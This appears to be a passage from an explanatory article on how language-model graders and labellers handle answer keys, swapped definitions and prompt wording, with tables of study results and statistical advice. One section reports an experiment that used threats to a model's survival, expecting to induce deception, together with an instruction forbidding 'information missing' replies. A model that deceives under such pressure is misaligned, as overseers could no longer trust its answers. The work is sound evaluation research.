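| Changed | Original | Incorrect | 91.7 | 64.6 | 83.6 | 92.6 |
| Changed | Replacement | Correct | 26.8 | 74.9 | 98.2 | 98.7 |

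GPT-4o rejected 73% of the answers that matched the changed key, about twice what its gap of 37 points might suggest. But it also rejected most true answers that contradicted the key. In effect, it accepted only answers that agreed with both the key and its own knowledge.

Qwen 2.5 72B more often made the opposite mistake and accepted the true answer despite the key, doing so 77% of the time on SciQ. The reasoning version of Qwen3 30B made few errors with the changed key, and they were mostly of this kind too.

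*Task Matters* changed most of its tasks to multiple choice after finding that model-based grading of free-text answers became inaccurate when it involved a knowledge conflict.

### When stored knowledge overrides the key

Lee and colleagues also selected questions where a grader's own answer differed from the original reference and put the grader's answer in the key. The gap nearly vanished on NQ-Open. They conclude that graders can apply a key reliably when it doesn't contradict their stored knowledge.

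This test is less decisive than it looks. On these questions, the original key contradicted the grader's own answer. If any disagreement made graders ignore the key, they should have done clearly worse with the original key than with the new one. The near-zero gap means they did about equally well with both. This is likely because the graders' knowledge was weak on these questions, most of which they had answered wrongly. The original answers were also plausible.

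Other results fit the idea that the gap depends on how strong a grader's knowledge is. For questions about people, Lee and colleagues drew replacement names from the 50 people in PopQA whose Wikipedia pages were viewed most and the 50 whose pages were viewed least. The famous names caused larger gaps in every grader. A grader with a lot of information about Elizabeth II can rule her out as the winner of a goalkeeping award, but it may have no such information about an obscure person. On FreshQA, the gap was small for facts that change quickly and larger for stable ones, which models have probably learned more firmly.

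#### Prompts that tell the grader to follow the key

Lee and colleagues tried several prompts on GPT-4o. The most direct one stated that the key might differ from the model's own knowledge and that the model must grade only against the key. With random replacements, this prompt reduced the gap from 37.3 to 22.5 points on NQ-Open and from 48.7 to 34.1 on SciQ, but with plausible replacements the reduction was only 0.5 to 1.8 points. Solved examples with changed keys had little effect with random replacements and slightly widened the gap with plausible ones.

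Asking GPT-4o to write out its reasoning narrowed the gap for plausible replacements on every dataset. It widened the gap for random replacements on three of the four, to 66.2 points on SciQ. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. GPT-4o used its own knowledge to overrule the key in all of them. In the Mowgli case, it wrote that the key was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan.

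### Physics answers marked against true and false solutions

In other tests, graders followed a wrong answer key too readily. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 physics questions from school exams and university textbooks. The models marked each answer without a solution, with the official solution, and with a false one. DeepSeek-V3.2 made the false solutions by altering the official ones, for example changing a sign or multiplying a value by ten.

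The error in the table is the average difference between the model's mark and the human mark, as a share of the marks available. Three people marked every answer, and they differed from their own majority verdict by 0.051 on average. The last column applies the logic of the accuracy identity to these errors to show how many of the supplied solutions must be right for supplying them to reduce the model's error, if other false solutions are as misleading as those tested.

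| Grader | No solution | Official solution | False solution | Solutions that must be right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 | 72% |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 | 96% |

The official solutions helped every grader, but the false ones hurt more than the official ones helped. Still, the graders followed the false solutions only part of the time. On the 652 answers that people had given full marks, the graders took away between about 29% and 60% of the marks when given a false solution. A grader that always followed the false solution would have taken away nearly all of them, apart from any marks for correct working.

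#### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Lee and colleagues count it as a success when a model follows a false key, while Yeadon and colleagues count it as an error because they compare the models' marks with human marks.

The two studies also test different cases. GPT-3.5 wrote the physics answers without seeing the false solutions, so its answers would rarely have matched them. The physics results therefore mostly show how a grader treats a true answer when the key is false. GPT-4o followed the key in that case too, marking the true answer wrong 91.7% of the time on NQ-Open. But most of GPT-4o's failures came from false answers that matched a false key, and the physics study has almost no such cases.

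The length of the solutions probably doesn't explain the difference, since most of the physics questions carried only one or two marks. The kind of knowledge may matter more. A model may have stored the name of Mowgli's enemy, but it has to calculate the force on the bottom of a particular swimming pool. In the main physics test, the prompt asked only for a mark, which left little room for calculation. A solution that is wrong by a factor of ten also resembles a plausible replacement more than a random one.

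Models with strong knowledge can still be misled by a false solution, though. Gemini was the most accurate grader without a solution and the least misled by a false one, but Grok was the second most accurate and the most misled.

When Yeadon and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 a false solution, asking it to work step by step reduced its error from 0.369 to 0.253. DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason before answering, had an error of 0.391, slightly higher than V3.2 without the step-by-step request. Although that increase is small, the pattern resembles Lee's results, in which written reasoning often made GPT-4o override an absurd key, while the reasoning versions of Qwen3 applied the key more consistently.

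#### Following a correct solution too literally

A correct solution can also cause mistakes. Yeadon and colleagues looked at answers on which all five models agreed with one another but not with the human markers. When the models were given the official solutions, the number of wrong answers that all five gave full marks fell from 13 to 2, but the number of right answers that all five gave zero rose from 9 to 12.

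Some of these right answers differed from the solution only in rounding. One question asked how much longer a 100-metre soccer field is than a 100-yard American football field. The official answer was 9.4 yards, and the models rejected 9.361. Others were rough estimates, such as the number of books that would fit in a library, for which the solution gave one value but not the range of acceptable answers.

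When models mark essays, a reference can lower their error without making the marking better. Yeadon and colleagues gave the models five sample scripts with the marks people had awarded. The average error of the models' combined marks fell from 13.4 to 3.2 points out of 100, lower than the 6.8 points by which two human markers typically differed. But the models' ranking of the essays still bore almost no relation to the human ranking. The sample scripts had similar marks, so a model could achieve a low error by giving every essay about the same mark. The human markers hardly agreed on the ranking either, so it was a poor standard.

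### Swapped label definitions

The label "neutral" means different things in a film review and in a test of logical inference, so labelling prompts often include definitions. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) gave four now-obsolete models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, definitions attached to the wrong labels.

In one example, the first sentence describes a doctor and her assistant looking through medical manuals, and the second says that a doctor is studying. The original label is "neutral", because the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it. When Mohammadi and colleagues attached that definition to "entailment", Llama 3 followed it and answered "entailment". The scoring still used the original labels, so this counted as a mistake. A labeller therefore scores better by ignoring the swapped definitions than by following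 them.

The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Each cell shows the score with the correct definitions, then the average over every possible way of mismatching them. e-SNLI is the inference task in the example, WellXplain is about which aspect of well-being a post concerns, and HateXplain is about hate speech.

| Labeller | e-SNLI | WellXplain | HateXplain |
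| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.83 / 0.74 | 0.35 / 0.17 | 0.42 / 0.27 |
| Llama 3 | 0.42 / 0.34 | 0.20 / 0.15 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| Phi-3 | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.32 / 0.11 | 0.20 / 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.10 / 0.07 | 0.05 / 0.05 |

If a labeller always follows the definitions it is given, swapping them only renames its answers, so its scores over all the arrangements, including the correct one, average exactly zero. GPT-4 scored 0.83 on e-SNLI with the correct definitions. If it had also followed the swapped ones, its average over the five wrong arrangements of the three labels would have been −0.83/5, or about −0.17. It averaged 0.74, so it mostly ignored the swapped definitions.

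GPT-4's scores fell much further on the two specialised tasks, which suggests it relied more on the definitions in those tasks. Mohammadi and colleagues write both that models generally prioritise the definitions in the prompt and that they often fall back on what they have learned, especially in general tasks. The e-SNLI scores support the second statement.

Adding correct definitions raised every model's score on HateXplain but lowered every model's score on e-SNLI, for instance from 0.86 to 0.80 for GPT-4 and from 0.57 to 0.32 for Mistral.

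Another test wrongly defined both "entailment" and "neutral" as cases where the sentences contradict each other, and "contradiction" as a case where the second sentence must be true. Nobody could apply these definitions consistently, because two labels had much the same meaning and none covered the neutral cases. GPT-4 pointed out the conflict and declined to answer, while the other three models gave labels anyway.

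### Errors that remain after better instructions

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, studied how often a better prompt corrects a labeller's mistakes. Nine models labelled messages from five datasets as toxic or not, at first given only the label's name. The researchers then added the dataset's own definition, four labelled examples, or both. They also tried definitions from other datasets and prompts with automatically selected examples.

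On average, a new prompt corrected 34.8% of a model's original errors. It corrected 51.8% of errors made with a stated confidence of 60% to 70%, but 20.8% of those made with a confidence above 90%. In a separate test, the researchers added examples, the definition and a request to reconsider over three turns of one conversation. By the third turn, the models had corrected 18.7% of their errors, though a tendency to repeat their first answers may have contributed to this low rate.

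Casanova and colleagues overstate their result when they describe nearly two-thirds of the errors as resistant to any prompting strategy. The figure is an average over prompts, so an error that remained under one prompt may have disappeared under another. The published counts also appear to include each error eight times, once per prompt. Only five of the prompts that added information had no mismatched definitions, so at least three of the eight must have contained a definition from another dataset.

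The correction rate also leaves out the right labels that the new prompts changed to wrong ones. The models started with an average accuracy of 80.3%, so correcting 34.8% of the errors should have added about seven points. Across the prompts with definitions or examples, average accuracy rose by only about half a point, so the prompts must have made about 8% of the right labels wrong. Wrong labels were more than four times as likely to change as right ones, but the gain was small because the models started with about four times as many right labels as wrong ones.

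Some of the remaining errors may come from missing information rather than from a model ignoring its instructions. Some messages were single words from game chats, such as "noob", and whether these are toxic depends on a conversation that the model couldn't see. A written definition may also leave out conventions that the original annotators used.

The models did respond to the mismatched definitions in the prompt. Narrow definitions, which required an attack on a group such as a race or religion, made models apply the label 7 to 12 percentage points too rarely. The broadest definition, from online gaming, made them apply it 13 points too often. Accuracy changed less, because messages that are toxic under one definition are often toxic under another. With one mismatched definition, accuracy was even higher than with the datasets' own, at 82.6% against 82.0%.

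The models' average confidence was similar with the right definition (88.1%) and the wrong ones (85.0% to 90.6%), so a low confidence score can't be used to find a wrong definition. The similarity is reasonable if the scores measure confidence that a message fits the definition supplied.

### Which behaviour the prompt should ask for

Whether ignoring a reference is a failure depends on what the verdict is for. If an answer key records a fact that changed after the model's training, the model should follow the key because its own knowledge is out of date. It should also follow the reference when questions are about a fictional world, or when a website's operators want to apply their own rule about hate speech. If a labeller substitutes another definition of hate speech, its labels don't measure what the operators asked about.

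If the purpose of grading is to find out whether a student understands physics, the student shouldn't lose marks because the reference solution is wrong. The grader should work out the answer independently and give credit for it. The physics prompt didn't clearly require this. Its instructions were to compare each answer with the solution and be strict. They allowed credit for a different correct method but didn't cover the possibility that the solution was wrong.

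A grading prompt needs to state whether "correct" means "agrees with the key" or "true", and what to do when the two conflict. It can also ask the model to report suspected mistakes in the key separately, so that they don't affect the mark. For numbers and explanations, it should state how much an answer may differ from the reference.

Clear instructions don't always make a model rely on a passage or ignore it as told. In *Task Matters*, GPT-5.2 had to answer from a passage alone, and its accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its stored knowledge than when it agreed. When the instructions were to ignore the passage and use stored knowledge, accuracy fell from 89.2% with an agreeing passage to 33.7% with a plausible contradictory one. Stronger instructions changed the scores, but accuracy was still lower when the passage contradicted stored knowledge.

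One possible check is to grade each answer twice, with and without the key, and have a person review the cases where the marks differ. Yeadon and colleagues tested a similar idea by comparing the marks the five models gave without solutions. The 20% of questions on which the models disagreed most contained 59% of the error in their combined marks. Using disagreement to choose what to review worked for short physics questions with a single right answer, but for essays it did worse than choosing scripts at random.

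## How much of the effect comes from the wording of the prompt

Adding a classifier's label to the film review prompt gives the model a reference answer, but it also makes the prompt longer, adds a field and repeats the word "negative". The sentence that introduces the label may also sound confident or doubtful. Any of these changes could affect accuracy, even if the model gives the label no weight.

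Comparing right reference answers with wrong ones avoids most of this problem, because the two prompts differ only in the answer given. In the medical exam test described earlier, ChatGPT 5 scored 74 points higher with right hints than with wrong ones, and prompt length and format can't explain that gap. Scores with and without a reference answer often differ by only a few points, and length or format could explain some of those differences.

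### Format and paraphrase

Sclar, Choi and colleagues measured how much formatting alone could change a model's score in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023). They kept the instructions, solved examples and questions the same but varied details such as capitalization, spacing, the punctuation after "Answer" and the numbering of the options. For each of 53 tasks, they tried ten formats and recorded the gap between the best and worst scores. The median gap was 7.5 points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points in a search over 320 formats. These models are all now obsolete.

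The gap between the best and worst of ten formats is larger than the usual difference between two of them. If the scores follow a bell curve and that gap is 7.5 points, two formats picked at random differ by less than 3 points on average.

The scoring may also have made the models look more sensitive than they were. Sclar and colleagues mostly took the answer with the highest probability as the model's choice. As *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) points out, such probabilities depend on the exact words of each answer, so two phrasings of the same answer can get different scores.

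In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and two ways of scoring. On a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates when they compared the probabilities of the options, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when another model judged Gemma's written answers. (They also report a range of 17 points for the judged answers, but probably meant 1.7, because 12 scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 can't differ by more than about 2.5 points.) On maths problems, a rule-based scorer that recognised equivalent expressions gave similarly stable results.

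Anagnostidis and Bulian also scored answers by probability, so the format of their prompts may have affected their influence scores.

The average score can stay stable across templates even when many individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under all 12 templates. The answers were either all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions, but for only 52% of those from GPQA.

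#### Evidence that current models are still sensitive

Scoring doesn't explain the whole effect. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked models to write the letter of their answer, so the results don't depend on ranking probabilities. They changed the questions without changing the right answers. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell from the original prompt to the worst version for each type of change, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

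| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typos, split words and similar | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Padding with spaces, quotation marks or line breaks | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added text, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

The row for added text is the closest comparison to supplying a reference answer, because typos, unlike reference answers, make a question harder to read. These figures overstate the usual effect because they come from the worst version of each type. Romanou and colleagues also ran each prompt only once, so some of the losses may be due to chance.

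Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, separated the effect of wording from that of chance. Four models answered seven paraphrases of each question, five times per paraphrase. When Qwen-3 8B answered the same wording of a TruthfulQA question twice, one answer was right and the other wrong 6.6% of the time. With two different wordings, this happened 17.2% of the time. Rewording changed correctness more than repetition did in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

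Rewording can also turn a wrong answer into a right one, so the changes partly cancel out in the average. In an example from *The Wording Effect* (2026), Phi-4 replied that it lacked the information when a question asked how much less thick one book was than another. The correct answer was 188 mm with both wordings.

### Wording matters less when the prompt explains the task

Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, varied the content and the wording of prompts separately. They used three codebooks, the instructions that researchers write for people who label text. One explained how to recognise a promise in a message from an economics game. The other two explained how to judge a player's level of strategic reasoning, one in a voting game and the other in a set of coordination games.

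They split each codebook into category definitions, a description of the game, the underlying theory (for the two strategy tasks) and worked examples, then tested prompts with different amounts of each. The table shows percentage agreement with human annotators, first for a prompt with one-line category descriptions, then for the codebook without its examples, and then with them.

| Model | Promises | Strategy, voting | Strategy, coordination |
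| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.4 | 73.2 / 74.2 / 88.2 | 47.4 / 81.3 / 84.0 | 49.6 / 81.0 / 81.7 |
| GPT 5.4-nano | 60.9 / 64.3 / 72.0 | 52.5 / 70.2 / 78.3 | 53.1 / 68.9 / 70.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 70.5 / 66.2 / 86.7 | 50.1 / 83.0 / 83.6 | 43.6 / 74.6 / 77.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 64.1 / 63.3 / 78.5 | 53.1 / 70.8 / 82.8 | 38.8 / 64.4 / 68.2 |

The codebooks needed few changes, mainly removing details such as payments to annotators. Çelebi and Penczynski report 82–88% agreement across the four models, but only GPT 5.4 reached that range on all three tasks. The others scored between 68% and 87%. All scores exclude messages on which the two human annotators disagreed, which were probably the hardest.

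Adding the codebook changed accuracy by more than 30 points on some tasks. Formatting had much smaller effects. When the prompt had only one-line descriptions, 12 of 48 comparisons between formats showed a significant difference. With the full codebook, 2 of 48 did, in opposite directions. When the prompt contained no examples, translating it into Turkish or German and back changed accuracy by less than a point. Adding irrelevant text had no significant effect on GPT 5.4, but it affected the smaller models when the prompt had no examples.

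One kind of framing, a sentence naming the type of game, did raise GPT 5.4's accuracy by about 3 points on two tasks, even with the full codebook. Some published effects of reference answers are no larger than that.

A finding of "no significant effect" also does not rule out effects of this size. Çelebi and Penczynski counted a difference as significant only if chance would produce one at least that large in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests. The voting task had 493 messages. If only one of two prompts led to a correct answer on 10% of those messages, an accuracy gap of 4.5 percentage points would not be significant.

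Reasoning had mixed effects when the prompt contained little information. At a high reasoning setting, GPT 5.4 gained 9.5 points on promises and 19.7 on the coordination games, but lost 11.5 on the voting game. With the codebook in the prompt, its scores changed by between −1.2 and +1.2 points, while the three other models still gained 6.5 to 9.4 points on promises.

Çelebi and Penczynski conclude that sensitivity to wording mostly comes from weak models or from prompts that leave the task unclear. They build on *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026), which compared prompts of about five words with prompts that described the task in about 25 words. They did not test reference answers, but a classifier's label might also have more effect in a prompt that says little about the task, where it gives the model a clue about what the categories mean.

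Looking for the best wording may not help much. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 grading prompts and found that no feature, such as calling the model an expert, consistently raised agreement between models.

### Instructions that come with the supplied text

Some wording changes what the model is supposed to do. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) reports an experiment on threats to a model's survival, which the author had expected to make the model deceptive. An instruction that changed what the model was supposed to do mattered more than the threats. The tasks were to recognise questions that had no answer, ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous, and find mistakes in proposed solutions.

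The threatening prompt also told the models to answer every question with a letter and never to say that information was missing. With this prompt, eight of eleven models lost 12 to 30 percentage points of accuracy. The same eight models also lost accuracy when a harmless message about a quality audit replaced the threat and the instruction stayed. The table shows the change in percentage points for some of the models.

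| Model | Threat and instruction | Harmless message and instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −30.2 | −9.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | −20.8 | −17.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −19.2 | −12.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −16.2 | −26.9 |
| Qwen3-80B | −13.6 | −12.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | −11.9 | −15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.3 | −2.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | −2.9 |

A neutral passage of about 200 tokens made no significant difference to ten of the eleven models, so length was not the cause. A threat without the instruction had almost no effect, although that prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, which may have protected the models. In DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, adding the threat to the instruction tripled the loss of accuracy that the instruction caused alone.

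The instruction forbade the reply that counted as correct on unanswerable questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on these fell from 100% to 15.7%, while its accuracy on comparable answerable questions fell by about one percentage point. The model was obeying the prompt, so the drop doesn't mean it had become worse at answering. A hint experiment could have the same problem if it added a hint and an order to reply only with a letter at the same time.

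Lai and Huang (2026) found in *FutureBench* that an instruction can also determine how much weight a model gives to supplied evidence. They wrote three passages of similar length for each of 3,629 questions about news events. One supported the right answer, one supported a false answer and one contained no answer. The basic prompt let the models use both the passage and their own knowledge. The Verify prompt told them to check whether the passage was trustworthy, but also to base their decision mainly on it.

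On events from before the models' training ended, Verify raised the share of false answers that the models adopted, from 33.9% to 87.0% for o4-mini and from 42.7% to 74.8% for GPT-5.1. It also lowered o4-mini's accuracy with true passages from 85.8% to 64.2%, mostly because the model declined to answer.

Lai and Huang then tested the priority rule without the request to check, using 902 more recent events. With the basic prompt, o4-mini adopted 82.3% of the false answers. It adopted 97.3% when the prompt gave the passage priority without asking for a check, and 95.6% with Verify. The priority rule therefore seems to have caused the increase, though the prompts also differed in other wording.

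A third approach was to warn the model that the passage might be deliberately misleading and tell it to prioritize its own knowledge. On the older events, this recovered 82.5% to 98.9% of the right answers lost with Verify, depending on the model. Accuracy with true passages stayed within a point of its level under the basic prompt. This is stronger evidence that warnings help than Guo's test, in which nearly all the suggested answers were wrong. But a model needs some knowledge to fall back on, and on the recent events o4-mini adopted 75.2% of the false answers despite the warning.

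### A test that separates the answer from its wording

A sound test of a reference answer needs several controls:

1. Use the same questions, model settings and scoring in every condition, and report unusable replies separately.
2. Compare the reference answer with no added text and with neutral text of the same length.
3. Give every question a right reference answer in one condition and a wrong one in another.
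4. Write several paraphrases of the prompt in advance and report the results for all of them, not just the best.
5. Run every prompt several times, including the one without a reference answer.

Blank space is a poor choice for the neutral text in step 2, which controls for the length of a rationale, because it can lower accuracy more than ordinary text does. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that longer prompts could lower accuracy even when the extra length was only whitespace. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, compared kinds of filler on small models. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on exam questions fell from 59.1% to 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of ordinary but irrelevant text, and to 36.0% with whitespace. In a separate task, where the model had to find a code in a long text, statements that gave a different code lowered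 accuracy far more than neutral text did.

The filler also shouldn't name any of the possible answers. To test whether merely mentioning an answer matters, experimenters can add a condition that mentions one without recommending it.

#### Why the no-hint prompt needs repeated runs

If a model has a 50% chance of getting each of 200 questions right, it will get about 100 wrong on the first run. When the experimenters add a hint that has no effect and rerun those 100 questions, the model will get about 50 right, and the hint will seem to have corrected half of the errors. If they also rerun the questions the model first got right, the same hint will seem to have spoiled about half of those answers.

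In the July 2026 replication of the hint experiments, the researchers repeated the no-hint prompt on questions that the models had first answered wrongly. The models got about 41% of them right on at least one run, so some of the apparent corrections didn't need the hint.

In one check, the researchers left these questions out, but this also removes many questions of medium difficulty. They could instead keep them and compare the hinted runs with new no-hint runs on the same questions. The 41% would be too large a correction because it includes every question answered correctly in at least one of several runs.

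### How uncertain is a two-point drop?

Suppose a model answers 500 questions with and without a reference answer, and its accuracy is two percentage points lower with it, a net loss of 10 right answers. The strength of this evidence depends on how many individual results changed. The model might have lost 15 right answers and gained 5, or lost 55 and gained 45.

McNemar's test, which is standard for such paired results, uses only the questions answered correctly under one prompt but not the other. If the added text made no difference, each changed result would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains this logic with a small example.

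Let L be the number of answers lost, G the number gained and n the number of questions. The standard error, which measures how much the change in accuracy would typically vary from one sample of questions to another, is

standard error = √(L + G − (L − G)²/n) / n

If the model loses 30 correct answers and gains 20, the standard error is √(50 − 100/500)/500, or 1.4 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed change, so it runs from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 0.8. The table gives the same calculation for other splits, and its last column shows how often coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven.

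| Lost / gained | Results that changed | 95% interval, in points | Chance of a split this uneven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 / 5 | 4% | −3.7 to −0.3 | 4% |
| 30 / 20 | 10% | −4.8 to +0.8 | 20% |
| 55 / 45 | 20% | −5.9 to +1.9 | 37% |

Many papers report only the two accuracies, so readers can't tell which row applies. They can still estimate the standard error of the difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that it is usually close to √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. At 80% accuracy on 500 questions, that is 1.8 points, so a two-point drop would not be distinguishable from chance. The standard error may be smaller for one model given two similar prompts than for two different models.

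Researchers can also estimate the smallest effect an experiment is likely to detect before they run it. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the difference that a test has an 80% chance of detecting. It is about 2.8 × √(d/n), where d is the share of results that change and n is the number of questions. With 500 questions and 10% of results changing, the difference is about 4 percentage points. Detecting a two-point drop as reliably would take almost 2,000 questions.

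Running each question several times can reduce the number of questions needed. Wang estimates that, on a coding benchmark with 164 problems, a paired comparison needs a difference of about 8 points to be significant with one run per problem, but only 2 to 4 points after averaging many runs.

Adding more questions or runs does not test whether the result holds for other wordings. Suppose the effect of the reference answer has a standard deviation of 2 points across paraphrases. In the example with 30 losses and 20 gains, including this variation raises the standard error for a single wording from 1.4 to 2.4 points. Averaging over five wordings reduces it to 1.7 points or less.
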